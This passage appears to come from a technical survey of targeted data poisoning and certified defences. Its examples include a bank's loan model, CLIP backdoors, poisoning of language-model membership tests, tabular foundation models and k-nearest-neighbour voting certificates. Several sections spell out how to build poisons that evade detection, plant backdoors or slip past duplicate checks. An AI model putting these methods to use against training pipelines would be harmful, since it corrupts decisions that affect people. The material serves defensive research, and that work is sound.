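Suppose the bank trains a neural network on all its records and measures distances in one of the network's layers. The false records then affect φ, which determines which records count as near. The assumption that every false record lies inside N(x) restricts the attacker much less if the attacker can affect where N(x) is.

Learning the neighbourhood from the data also changes the attacker's task, as it did with the filters that Steinhardt and colleagues studied. Against a fixed filter and a given model, an attacker does the most harm by putting every false point at the single worst location. This is not true in general when the filter depends on the data, because some false points can move the filter's boundary while others exploit the move. An attacker could divide the budget in the same way against a learned neighbourhood.

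Poisoning can corrupt a learned map early in training. CLIP models learn from pairs of images and captions to give an image and its caption similar vectors. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) reports that when 0.01% of the training pairs were poisoned, the poisoned pairs became inseparable from clean ones after one pass through the data. A defender who looks for outliers in the learned space only after training may therefore find none. The paper's proposed defence filters out most of the poisoned pairs before the main training begins.

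*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) considers a defender who can trust neither a downloaded encoder (a network used as a feature map) nor the dataset for the new task. The method starts with a few training examples chosen by a very strict standard and gradually adds more. The selection rule relies on clean examples outnumbering poisoned ones in each class, which is a reasonable assumption for a whole class but can fail inside a neighbourhood. The bank's attacker controls 60% of N(x), so a defender who applied the rule there could trust the false records.

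### What a separate map buys and costs

The simplest solution is to compute image features with a fixed formula instead of a trained network. Jia and colleagues use a standard hand-designed method that describes images by the directions of their edges, and avoid pre-trained networks because these may also be poisoned. But the hand-designed features give a much weaker guarantee. When they used CLIP features instead and assumed that CLIP was clean, the accuracy that k-nearest neighbours could guarantee on CIFAR-10 against 500 poisoned examples rose by 43.0%.

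Suya and colleagues also found that better features help. They trained feature extractors on CIFAR-10 images without the ships and trucks, then trained linear classifiers to tell ships from trucks. Deeper extractors trained for longer generally separated the two classes more cleanly and appeared to make the classifiers more resistant to poisoning. The attacks were designed to reduce overall accuracy, so the result only suggests that better features would also help protect a single target.

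A map that the attacker cannot alter also limits which feature vectors the attacker can produce. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) tests this on a fixed CLIP encoder with 1,500 poisoned points (3% of the data). Two attacks that wrote false feature vectors directly lowered accuracy from 92.30% by 44.51 and 42.99 percentage points. An attack that had to construct images with suitable features lowered it by 7.05 points. This smaller drop was measured after anomalous points were removed, so the need to construct images does not explain all of the difference.

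The bank would gain less from this protection because its features are numbers such as income and debt, which an attacker can type into a false application. A fixed map limits the attacker most when raw inputs are complicated and few of them produce a given feature vector.

Training the encoder separately doesn't guarantee that it is clean. *CleanCLIP* (2023) fine-tuned a public CLIP model on poisoned data to plant a backdoor. The backdoor worked 94.6% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. A bank that judged the encoder by its accuracy would hardly notice. After further fine-tuning on 250,000 clean image-caption pairs, the backdoor still worked 17% of the time, and accuracy was 57%.

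A separate map has another drawback, even if it is clean. Its measure of which inputs are similar may differ from that of the model making the predictions, in which case records that the map places far from x can still change the model's behaviour at x.

### Poisons outside the declared neighbourhood

The clearest evidence of such a disagreement comes from membership inference, the task of determining from a trained model whether a particular text was in its training data. A publisher might use such a test in a copyright case. Because a paraphrase may matter as much as an exact copy, some researchers count a text as a member if the training data contain any text in its neighbourhood.

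In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can reverse the results of these tests without changing the correct answers. They consider two attacks on a target text x. In the first, the attacker replaces texts inside N(x) with other texts inside N(x), so x remains a member. This is the confined swap, so it has a published definition for a single target, but for a membership test rather than a classifier's label. In the second, the attacker replaces texts outside N(x) with other texts outside N(x), so x remains a non-member.

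PoisonM makes a poison outside the neighbourhood of x by starting from a real neighbour and replacing one token at a time until the text leaves the neighbourhood. It picks replacements that keep the language model's internal activations similar to those for x, so the finished poison is far from x by the declared distance but close to x in the model's representation. To make a poison inside the neighbourhood, it starts from an unrelated text and changes it until it only just qualifies as a neighbour.

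The main experiments used Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 background texts and 500 target texts. Another 500 targets were held out as non-members. The attacker used one poison for each member and ten for each non-member. The table shows results on the AI4Privacy dataset for the test that did best without an attack. This test compares the model's loss on a text with another model's. Each result is an AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The third column gives the result for the strongest of three simpler attacks that use only poisons outside N(x).

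| Texts count as neighbours if | No attack | Simple outside attack | PoisonM |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share a run of seven tokens | 0.647 | 0.250 | 0.089 |
| Their embeddings have cosine similarity of at least 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.422 | 0.281 |
| Their normalised edit distance is at most 0.48 | 0.642 | 0.446 | 0.337 |
| They are identical | 0.625 | 0.036 | 0.022 |

An embedding is a vector meant to capture a text's meaning, and edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Under exact matching, N(x) contains only x itself, so every poison lies outside it, and outside poisons cause the entire fall to 0.022. In the other rows, PoisonM combines inside and outside poisons, but outside poisons alone were enough to make the test do worse than guessing, as the third column shows.

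The embeddings came from a separate model that the attacker did not corrupt. The test still failed because the poisoned language model represents the texts differently.

When Mangaokar and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood by requiring a shorter shared run of tokens, poisons outside it did less harm and poisons inside it did more. They also prove a related limit for an attacker who may replace every neighbour of x. The sum of a test's advantage over guessing on clean data and its advantage under attack is at most the average error with which the poisons imitate the texts they replace. If the imitation is perfect, the sum is at most zero, so a test that beats guessing on clean data must do worse than guessing under attack by at least the same margin.

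A membership test measures a model's loss, but the bank cares about the model's output. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found a similar failure in outputs. They trained language models, deleted from the data 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word, and trained again from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. When the researchers instead deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could still complete about 1%. Each of these remaining passages that the researchers looked up had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed.

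Liu and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose by making up to 2,000 damaged versions of a recent text, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. With about half the tokens in each version replaced at random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original word for word. Each version is a poor copy, but together they contain the entire text. A rule that checks training points one at a time can therefore miss a set of points that jointly determine the output at x. Liu and colleagues argue that a better distance would not fix this, because the information lies in how the whole set was constructed.

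These results mean that if a defender draws N(x) with one measure of closeness and a neural network generalises according to another, clean data inside N(x) do not guarantee a clean prediction at x. They make it riskier to assume confinement merely because the points that affect the prediction ought to be close to x. They do not refute any theorem about confined attackers, since a confined attacker cannot place poisons outside N(x).

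The experiments' numbers do not apply to attacks that change a label, because a small shift can push a membership score across a threshold, whereas changing a label requires enough influence to overcome the evidence for it in the clean data. The experiments also used ten outside poisons per target, none with false labels, and fine-tuned on text for one pass. Poisons outside a fixed N(x) cannot affect a vote taken only among the records inside it.

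### Poisons that become near-clones

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) analyses poisons that end up very close to the target in the model's representation. It uses kernel ridge regression as a model of very wide neural networks. This method predicts with a weighted sum of similarities, f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ), and penalises large weights.

Suppose m identical poisons sit at a point ζ with label y, and K(ζ, ζ) = 1. If the influence of all other data on them is negligible, each poison's weight satisfies A + cαᵢ = y, where A is the sum of the m poison weights and c grows with the penalty and the size of the dataset. Adding the m equations gives A = ym/(c + m). The poisons therefore shift the prediction at x by

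Δf(x) = K(x, ζ) · ym/(c + m).

With c = 10, 10 poisons produce half of the largest possible shift and 90 produce nine tenths of it. The first few poisons matter most, and K(x, ζ) scales every poison's effect.

The theory also predicts how easily a defender can detect the attack by looking for unusual curvature, meaning places where the loss bends sharply as the input changes. For a Gaussian kernel, the leading part of the curvature is (r²/ℓ⁴)(Δf)², where r is the distance between x and ζ. With ℓ = 1, the similarity is 0.61 at r = 1 and 0.995 at r = 0.1. The closer poison is more effective, but it produces a hundredth of the curvature for the same shift in the prediction. Granziol calls the case where r is much smaller than ℓ the near-clone regime, and concludes that attacks there can succeed without being detected by methods that search for curvature.

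Poisons don't have to start out as near-copies of the test input. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the final-layer features of each class tend to cluster around a single mean, a pattern known as neural collapse. The features of a mislabelled image can then move towards those of the class it is labelled as, even though its pixels still resemble its true class.

Granziol compared raw pixels with learned features using backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned. In a two-dimensional projection of the pixels, the trigger did not visibly change how the images of one class were distributed. In the features just before the network's final layer, it moved the images towards the target class. The distance from the target class's mean to the means of the nine other classes fell from between 5.1 and 6.2 units to between 1.1 and 1.8, and each of the nine classes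 became more tightly clustered.

This is good evidence that the features converge, but weaker evidence for the near-clone regime, which requires r to be small compared with ℓ. The paper does not measure how far the remaining distances affect the theory. The test images also carried a trigger, so the attacker changed the inputs as well as the training data. The confined attacker cannot change x, but can place exact copies of x with a false label, as Alparslan does with tabular data. These copies have r = 0 under every feature map.

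The formula also assumes that the poisons dominate the change at x. In the bank's neighbourhood, 20 honest records may remain close to the applicant, and they would reduce the shift. The result is most relevant to a target in a sparse region, where there are few honest points to offset the poisons.

Granziol's defence penalises models whose loss changes quickly with the input, which in the kernel model amounts to a longer length scale ℓ. Granziol argues that this makes the near-clone condition harder to meet. That does not follow if r stays fixed, because a larger ℓ makes r/ℓ smaller. The experiments give the defence some support, but it is fragile. With 2% poison and a strong penalty, the attack succeeded 6.63% of the time and accuracy was 75.17%. Training for five times as long raised accuracy to 79.05%, but the attack's success rate rose to 70.68%.

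### Naming the space

Two examples can be close in input space but far apart in a representation, or the other way round. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, notes that two images with similar pixels may be very far apart in a deep network's features. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes the reverse case, a feature-collision attack. The attacker starts with an image from another class, blends in a faint copy of the target, and adjusts the result until its features match the target's. The poison lies inside N(x) in feature space but still resembles the original image in pixel space.

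The defence in that paper removes training images whose labels disagree with most of their neighbours in feature space, and it stopped every feature-collision attack in the test. But the researchers first trained the feature network on clean data alone. The defence also needs honest labels to be the majority near the target. If false records made up 60% of N(x), it could remove the honest ones.

A certificate for a neighbourhood in feature space can sometimes also cover one in input space. If a defender can prove that the feature map never stretches distances by more than a factor L, then every input within r of x has features within Lr of x's features. A certificate for attacks inside the feature-space ball of radius Lr therefore also covers attacks inside the input-space ball of radius r. The converse fails, because distant inputs may have almost identical features. *Feature-Space Smoothing*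 (2026) works on the first direction, limiting how far a small change to an image can move its features. It studies frozen encoders such as CLIP and uses 10,000 noisy copies of each image to estimate how robust its features are.

A guarantee about "nearby" poison must therefore specify the space, the distance and the rule that defines N(x), and whether the attacker could have influenced the feature map. The bank's guarantee is easiest to interpret if the bank predicts by taking a vote among records in a fixed region of income, debt and years in work, because the same region limits the attacker and determines the prediction. If the bank uses a neural network instead, a guarantee about records with similar incomes and debts does not cover every record that the network represents as similar.

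## How much damage do nearby points do?

An exact copy of the target with a false label is the most direct evidence a single training point can give against the true label. In late 2026, Alparslan measured how often such copies change the predictions of two tabular foundation models and three conventional learners.

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that makes predictions about a table without being trained on it. Its developers train it in advance, mostly on synthetic tables. A bank would give it past loan applications with their outcomes, along with the new application, and the model would return a prediction in a single pass. The labelled rows are the model's context, and they play the role of a training set. If the bank reads the context from a live database, a false record takes effect at the next prediction, and the attacker can delete it afterwards. The most obvious attacker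 is an employee who records the outcomes of past loans and also applies for one.

### False copies of one row

Alparslan drew 1,480 target rows from 30 public datasets, all with two classes and only numerical features. For each target, the attack overwrote one to five context rows with exact copies of the target that carried the wrong label. This is placement, since the overwritten rows came from anywhere in the context. The contexts held between 432 and 2,400 rows, so the copies never made up more than 1.2% of the data. In the control for each attack, the same copies carried the true label.

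The table shows the percentage of initially correct predictions that flipped under attack, averaged over the datasets. TabICL and TabPFN are the foundation models. Random forest and CatBoost combine many decision trees, and logistic regression is a linear classifier.

| Learner | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICL | 53 | 79 | 94 | 99 |
| TabPFN | 65 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
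| Random forest | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| CatBoost | 52 | 80 | 93 | 99 |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The false label caused the damage, since correctly labelled copies flipped only one target across all the tests. Those copies were more likely to help, and a single one corrected 79% of TabICL's original mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. The attacks changed the foundation models' average AUC on the remaining test rows by at most 0.001, so a bank that monitored overall performance would not have noticed them.

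One false copy of the target can flip the random forest's prediction. The forest takes a vote among 100 trees, each trained on a random resample of the data that includes any given row with a probability of about 63%. The trees keep splitting until every leaf holds rows of one class, so a tree that trains on the false copy puts it in a leaf with the false label. The target has identical features and lands in the same leaf, so about 63 of the 100 trees vote for the wrong class. The exception is a target with a genuine duplicate in the data, because no split can separate the duplicate from the false copy. All 16 targets that withstood one false copy in the forest had such a duplicate.

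Logistic regression, like other linear classifiers, is less local, and a single row among 2,400 hardly moves its boundary. It was much more vulnerable on a dataset in which only 0.2% of rows belonged to the rarer class. Each context there held four genuine rows of that class, so five copies with its label outnumbered them, and 56% of the predictions flipped. Logistic regression also had the lowest average AUC without an attack, 0.885, against 0.958 for TabICL and 0.962 for TabPFN, so a bank that chose it for its resistance to copies would make more mistakes in ordinary use.

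Flip rates varied widely between datasets. One copy flipped every attacked TabICL prediction on eeg-eye-state, but three copies flipped only 12% on puma8NH. CatBoost's predictions flipped about as often as TabICL's on average, but on different datasets, so a prediction's vulnerability depends on the model as well as the data.

Correctly labelled duplicates of the target gave strong protection. Seventeen targets already had at least one in the context, and adding a single mislabelled copy flipped none of their predictions in either foundation model. Adding five copies flipped some, but only for targets with three duplicates or fewer. This is the pattern to expect from a majority vote among rows with identical features, although 17 targets are too few to establish a rule.

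Alparslan selected datasets on which both foundation models perform well and ran every learner with default settings, so these rates are not estimates for tabular data in general. The study also tested only exact copies, so it doesn't show how quickly the effect fades as a false row moves away from the target.

### How one copy changes the weight of honest rows

TabPFN's final step is a weighted vote. The model gives each context row a weight, the weights add up to one, and the predicted probability of a class is the total weight of the rows with that label. When a single copy flipped a target's prediction, that copy received 31% of the weight on average, less than the majority it would need to decide the vote by itself.

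The rest came from genuine rows of the wrong class. Their share of the weight for these targets rose from 11% before the attack to 45% with the false copy present, which left the true class with 23%. The prediction would have held without this increase. If the copy had taken its 31% and the genuine rows had shared the other 69% in their old proportions, the wrong class would have ended up with about 39%.

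With three copies, the false rows took 72% of the weight and usually needed no help.

In the bank's vote, a genuine record labelled "default" counts as one vote for default, regardless of the other records in the neighbourhood. In TabPFN, one false record changes the weight of the genuine records. A certificate that assumes fixed votes, like those for nearest-neighbour methods, would not cover such a model.

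TabICL uses the context to turn the target row into an embedding, and a small network then predicts the label from that embedding, without an explicit vote. Among the targets that one copy flipped, the cosine similarity between the embeddings with and without the attack averaged 0.78, where 1 means no rotation. With five copies it averaged 0.51. The average embedding of each class barely moved, so the target's embedding had turned towards the wrong class.

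The target's neighbours changed as a result. Without an attack, about one of the 25 genuine rows nearest to a target in this space had the wrong label. After one copy, 20.7 of the 25 had the wrong label for targets that flipped, and 6.6 for those that held. An attacker who cannot touch the model or the genuine rows can therefore still change which genuine rows are close to the target at prediction time. Alparslan presents this as a description of what happens inside the model, because the experiment did not intervene on the embeddings to test what causes the flip.

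A confined attacker can be very effective with only a few false points inside N(x), but part of their effect may pass through clean rows outside N(x). A defender who knows that those rows are honest therefore still can't be sure that the model will use them well.

### Poisoning a whole group

In the earlier experiments on subpopulations, Jagielski and colleagues tested how far the damage spreads around the false points. They inserted mislabelled members of a group and measured how much the error rate rose on other members, which the attacker had never seen. They did this for both clusters and attribute groups.

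The table gives results for clusters when the attacker adds one false point for every honest point in the group, making the local fraction one half. Damage is the average rise in error, in percentage points, over the five worst-affected groups. The last column gives the rise in error on everyone else.

| Data | Model | Damage in the group | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | Small network | 34.3 | 1.4 |
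| CIFAR-10 images | Small network | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 images | Large network, fully retrained | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces | Large network, last layer retrained | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Faces | Large network, fully retrained | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews | Language model, last layers retrained | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Film reviews | Language model, fully retrained | 12.9 | 0.5 |

These are the worst cases, and the damage to most groups was smaller. The errors stayed largely within the group and were more common when the attacker could influence more of the network. Attribute groups in the census data were harder to poison, and the damage averaged 21.0 points across the worst five.

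The damage depended heavily on the feature space used to form the clusters. On CIFAR-10, clusters from the small network's last layer led to 32.7 points of damage, compared with 18.7 for clusters of raw pixels. When Jagielski and colleagues attacked the large network using clusters from a different network, the damage fell from 61.6 points to 15.7. A group that is compact in one model's representation may be scattered in another's, in which case false labels spread less well among its members.

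The attacker can also do more damage by altering the images than by only mislabelling randomly drawn group members. For ten groups of faces, with only the last layer retrained, mislabelled members did 8.4 points of damage on average at the same attack rate. Adjusting the images with influence functions, which estimate how each training point affects the loss on the target group, raised this to 38.6. The adjustment took about 5.4 hours per attack, too slow to run on the fully retrained network. A version that needed less computation did less damage to that network than mislabelling alone.

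Jagielski and colleagues also prove that learners which decide group by group cannot resist such attacks. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities to test whether larger networks behave more like those learners. The attacker relabelled existing members of an attribute group, so the attack was confined to that group. The local fraction was one half, two thirds or, for the photographs, up to four fifths.

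The attack generally did more damage to larger models. At a local fraction of two thirds, damage was 89% higher in the largest model than in the smallest for the census data, 45% higher for the comments and 22% higher for the photographs. At one half, the differences were 82% for the census data, 27% for the comments and zero for the photographs. A plot of artificial two-dimensional data suggests a reason. Logistic regression kept almost the same boundary after the attack, whereas a network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned group.

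The damage also depends on the size of the group. Even strong attacks did average damage of only 4 and 9 points to the smallest groups of comments and photographs. If the networks were fully local, relabelling two thirds of a group would reverse its predictions regardless of its size. In the largest groups, the damage was about the same for every model. Model size mattered most for groups of intermediate size. On one group of 314 comments, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82.

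So a high local fraction of false points is not enough to fool a network about a whole group, and their number matters too. Honest data outside a small group seem to keep the network's predictions for that group from changing, particularly in smaller models. Rose, Suya and Evans found no link between a group's size and its vulnerability in linear classifiers, so the pattern may be specific to networks.

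Gupta and colleagues conjecture that damage also depends on how plainly a group's defining features appear in the data. A census record states a person's education, but a network has to infer age or hair colour from a photograph, so people who share an attribute may not be close together in the model's internal representation. For groups making up 3% of the training set, damage reached about 80 points in the census data, 35 in the comments and 25 in the photographs.

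Hundreds of false rows could fail in these experiments, while one was enough in Alparslan's, but the results are compatible. Alparslan put the false label exactly at the target, while the group experiments averaged damage over members at varying distances from the false points. Low average damage to a small group is therefore weak evidence that a member is safe when a near-copy of it has a false label.

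### Easy and hard targets

The idea of placing poisons near a chosen target comes from feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2018. The poisons' features almost match the target's, so a classifier that fits the poisons is likely to give the target their label.

Since average success rates mix easy targets with hard ones, Xu and colleagues propose four measures of difficulty that require no attack.

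- Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of clean models that classify the target correctly, counted over many random starting points and after every round of training. On CIFAR-10 it used 100 starting points and 40 rounds, so each image's score summarises 4,000 predictions.
- The dominant prediction score replaces the true label with whichever label the models predict most often, which makes it usable when the true label is unknown.
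- Poisoning distance is the smallest single training step, in the direction that favours the wrong label, after which a clean model gives the target that label.
- The budget bound is a lower limit on the share of poisoned data needed to keep a model at the parameters which that step produces.

The first two give one score per target. The others give a separate score for each wrong label, which is useful because the attack's success depends on which label the attacker chooses. For ships, the average success rate was 67% for the hardest wrong label and 93% for the easiest.

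Xu and colleagues tested EPA with gradient matching, an attack that alters training images so that they push the model in the same direction as the mislabelled target would. The attack succeeded 93.83% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes with the lowest scores and 47.28% on the 50 with the highest. Part of this gap may arise because clean models often misclassify the low-scoring images anyway. But the gap was still large in a stricter test, which used a pre-trained network and only images that every clean model ended up classifying correctly. In that test, feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the easy targets and 1.2% of the hard ones, while bullseye polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, succeeded on 94.7% and 49.8%.

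In a test with ten easy and ten hard targets, gradient matching could poison 50 times as much data when attacking the hard targets, but it succeeded only slightly more often. Its success rate was 72.5% on hard targets with 5% of the data poisoned, and 70.0% on easy targets with 0.1% poisoned.

A defender could use these scores to decide which predictions to check, but they are better for identifying extremes than for ranking ordinary cases. Across 200 randomly chosen targets from one class, the correlation between EPA and attack success was −0.51 for bullseye polytope and only −0.14 for gradient matching. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the pattern sometimes reversed. In one test, gradient matching succeeded on 65.6% of the targets predicted to be hard and 25.0% of those predicted to be easy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training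 images. The model's final confidence cannot replace EPA, because some images with near-perfect confidence were easy to poison.

The attacker in these tests could alter images anywhere in the training set, so the scores do not directly measure exposure to a confined attacker. Alparslan's data are closer to that case. In TabPFN, the targets that one copy flipped had started with 11% of the weight on the wrong class, compared with 3% for the targets that did not flip. Together with the protection from genuine duplicates, this suggests that a confined attacker can most easily flip targets where the nearby clean data are divided between classes or only weakly support the correct one.

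### Filtering out the false points

Exact copies of the target are the most effective poison in Alparslan's sense, which is nearness to the target, but they are also the easiest to find. Before each prediction, the bank could search its records for a row whose features exactly match the applicant's. Alparslan's version of this check needs no model or threshold, and it found every false copy in the experiment.

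It also raised an alarm for 2% of ordinary test rows on average. The false-alarm rate was effectively zero in 19 of the 30 datasets, but it reached 18.7% in a wine dataset and 29.3% in a mammography dataset, where many genuine rows are identical. In the mammography data, these genuine duplicates sometimes have different labels. An alarm is therefore a reason to check a record but doesn't prove tampering.

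An attacker can evade the check by changing the copy's income by one unit. The bank could flag every record within a small distance of the applicant, but this would also flag honest neighbours, which are the records it most needs. If the attacker deletes the false row after the prediction, no later search will find it. Alparslan therefore recommends that operators also restrict who can write to the context and keep a log of the rows behind each prediction.

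A neighbour vote removes or relabels records that most of their neighbours contradict. It works against a few false copies among many honest records. Suppose the attacker places b copies at one point and all the honest records nearby have the true label. Each copy has b − 1 false neighbours at distance zero, so most of its k nearest neighbours contradict it when k is at least 2b − 1. For example, catching three copies requires a vote among at least five neighbours.

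The vote fails once the false records are the local majority. In the bank's neighbourhood, 30 records falsely show repayment and 20 honestly show default. Suppose the filter compares each record with the other 49:

- A false record has 29 neighbours that agree with it and 20 that disagree, so the filter keeps it.
- An honest record has 19 neighbours that agree and 30 that disagree, so the filter removes it.

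The filter deletes all 20 honest records and keeps all 30 false ones, which raises the local fraction of false records from 60% to 100%. If it relabels records instead of deleting them, all 50 will show repayment. Repeating the procedure does not help, because the remaining records all agree.

A wider vote can avoid this, since a confined attacker cannot add false records outside N(x). If the bank compares each record with its 199 nearest neighbours, and the 150 records just outside N(x) all show default, the 30 false records are outvoted. But if applicants like this one really differ from those around them, the wider vote would also delete 50 honest records of repayment. The bank would have to assume that the label does not change between N(x) and its surroundings, instead of trusting the nearest records.

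Image experiments show that neighbour-vote defences can miss most poisoned images even when the attacker leaves labels correct. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) let attackers poison 500 images in CIFAR-10 and tested Deep k-NN, the neighbour-vote defence that had stopped every feature-collision attack in its original evaluation. Deep k-NN detected 19 to 219 of the 500 on average, depending on the attack, and 46% to 91% of the images it removed were clean.

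Han and colleagues propose a filter that starts from a small set of examples an expert has checked. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this set contained two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, converts all images into vectors. The filter, called SAGE, then gives each unchecked image i the score

ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ)gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τsᵢⱼ).

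The sums run over the checked images, sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between images i and j, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. For example, if an image is equally similar to both known poisons and equally similar to all 20 clean images, SAGE removes it when its similarity to the poisons exceeds its similarity to the clean images by at least (ln 10)/τ, or about 0.18 for τ = 13. The filter can work with so few examples because it does not fit any parameters to them.

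SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every test of feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, while removing no more than 2% of the training data. With SAGE, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Without a defence, feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials and the other two attacks in at least 75%. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, but bullseye polytope's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

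In the weakest version of the gradient-matching attack, Deep k-NN removed only about 205 of 50,000 images, 19 of them poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10% and the model's accuracy fell by five percentage points. Removing so few images is unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the defended and undefended models may have differed in some other way. That difference could also explain part of the fall in attack success, including the fall under SAGE.

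SAGE needs someone to find genuine poisons first. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisons that alter an image slightly and leave its label correct. SAGE also relies on the remaining poisons resembling the known ones, and an attacker could make them more varied. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against such an attacker or with a checked set that contained mistakes.

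SAGE scores an image without using its class label, so a mislabelled copy of the target x gets the same score as an honest duplicate. Even if an expert confirmed that one record near the bank's applicant was false, a filter of this kind could only treat the surrounding records as suspect as a group, including the 20 honest ones.

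## What do voting certificates guarantee against a confined attacker?

A bank that cannot find the false records near an applicant may still be able to show that they didn't change its prediction. If it predicts by a vote, it can calculate the fewest votes that would have to change to alter the prediction, and compare that number with the most false records an attacker could have planted. It doesn't need a filter or a set of verified examples to do this.

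### Counting votes

Suppose the bank takes a vote among all records within a radius r of the applicant, and the result is 40 for default and 20 for repayment. If an attacker changes nine default labels to repayment, default still leads by 31 to 29, and a tenth change produces a tie. Therefore, no set of nine label changes can alter the prediction.

Jia and colleagues prove the general rule, both for a vote within a fixed radius and for a vote among the k nearest points. If the winning label has s_a votes and the runner-up has s_b, the prediction stays the same under any attack that modifies, adds or removes at most

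⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1

training examples. This version treats a tie as a loss. If the winning label also wins ties, the vote of 40 to 20 survives ten changes. As before, the bank can apply the formula to the records it received, even if some of them are false.

When the k nearest records vote, an insertion or deletion can do as much harm as a relabelling, because the number of votes stays at k. The proof also needs a fixed rule for breaking ties in distance, so that false records cannot affect the order of the genuine ones.

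In a radius vote, an insertion or deletion moves the margin by only one vote. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) shows that counting insertions and deletions separately from swaps roughly doubles the guarantee for a radius vote. The table gives the number of changes that a vote of 40 to 20 is certain to survive.

| Attack | Vote within a radius | Vote among the 60 nearest |
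|---|---|---|
| Relabelling or swap | 9 | 9 |
| Insertion | 19 | 9 |
| Deletion | 19 | 9 |

These numbers assume that the bank chose r or k without using data the attacker could corrupt. But many systems try several values of k on the training set and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that a false record far from x can then change k, and so change the prediction without being among the neighbours of x. A certificate based only on the vote would not account for this.

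Their own method also covers the choice of k. When it cannot prove that a prediction is stable, it searches for a set of records whose removal would change the prediction. On CIFAR-10, with up to 150 poisoned images, it determined whether every test prediction was stable, while the formula of Jia and colleagues did so for 10.0%. The comparison favours the newer method because the formula can only confirm that a prediction is stable, not that it is vulnerable.

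### Several applicants at once

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier is guaranteed to get right under any attack within the budget. The simplest way to bound it is to count the inputs the classifier gets right with a large enough certificate. But this allows the attacker a different corrupted training set for each input. If the attacker must use one training set for all inputs, they may be unable to cause all the errors at once.

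Suppose the bank correctly predicts default for one applicant and repayment for another, each by 40 votes to 20, and the attacker can make 12 changes. Neither prediction has a certificate for 12 changes. Because 12 false records can add at most 12 votes to the losing side, the attacker must also remove at least eight winning votes to overturn either prediction. A removed record has only one label, so it cannot have been a winning vote for both applicants. Overturning both predictions would therefore take 16 removals, but the attacker can make only 12. At least one prediction must survive, so the certified accuracy is 50% instead of zero.

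Jia and colleagues extend this argument to any group of inputs with different predicted labels. With a budget of e, overturning each prediction requires at least s_a − s_b − e removals, and the attacker can overturn only as many predictions as e removals allow. The argument works only for radius votes, because in a vote among the k nearest, a false record can push out winning votes for several inputs without any removals.

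One test of joint certificates used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Test inputs whose predictions were certain to withstand the attack, or that no grouping could help certify, went into groups of their own, and the rest formed groups of up to ten. With 1,000 poisoned images, joint certification raised the certified accuracy of the radius vote by 15.1%.

Finding the exact worst case for many inputs is much harder. Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023) prove in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* that choosing the best place for a single false point against a list of targets is NP-hard, even when only the nearest neighbour votes.

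A joint certificate is of little use to an individual applicant. It shows that at least one of the two predictions will stay the same but not which one, and an attacker who cares about one applicant will use the whole budget on that applicant. The certificate is more useful against an attacker with several targets. If the voting regions of two applicants do not overlap, no record votes on both and the attacker needs ten swaps for each, whereas the same ten swaps overturn both predictions if the regions coincide.

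### When confinement makes no difference

When N(x) is exactly the region where the bank takes its vote, a confined attacker is as strong as an unrestricted one. A swap inside the region can turn a winning vote into a vote for the runner-up, and no replacement elsewhere in the training set can do more. So if b replacements anywhere can overturn the prediction, b swaps inside N(x) can too. The attacker can't run out of winning votes to swap before succeeding, because the runner-up would then have every vote. The vote of 40 to 20 therefore survives nine swaps by either attacker. The two attackers are also equally strong when they relabel, insert or delete training examples.

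A vote among the k nearest records is almost as local when the attacker inserts records. Vartanian and colleagues show that inserted points matter only inside a ball around the target x, which they call its influencing region. Suppose the five nearest records, from nearest to farthest, show default, default, repayment, default and repayment. Two false records of repayment will overturn the vote if both are closer than the fourth-nearest record, because they push out the fourth and the fifth. False records of repayment farther away than the fourth can replace only the fifth, which already shows repayment, so the vote stays the same however many are inserted. An attacker who can insert records anywhere therefore still has to put some of them close to x to change the vote.

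### Splitting the data by hash

*Deep Partition Aggregation* applies the same counting to models of any kind, including neural networks. It works as follows.

1. A hash function turns each training record into a number, which assigns the record to one of T parts. For images, the number is simply the sum of the pixel values.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
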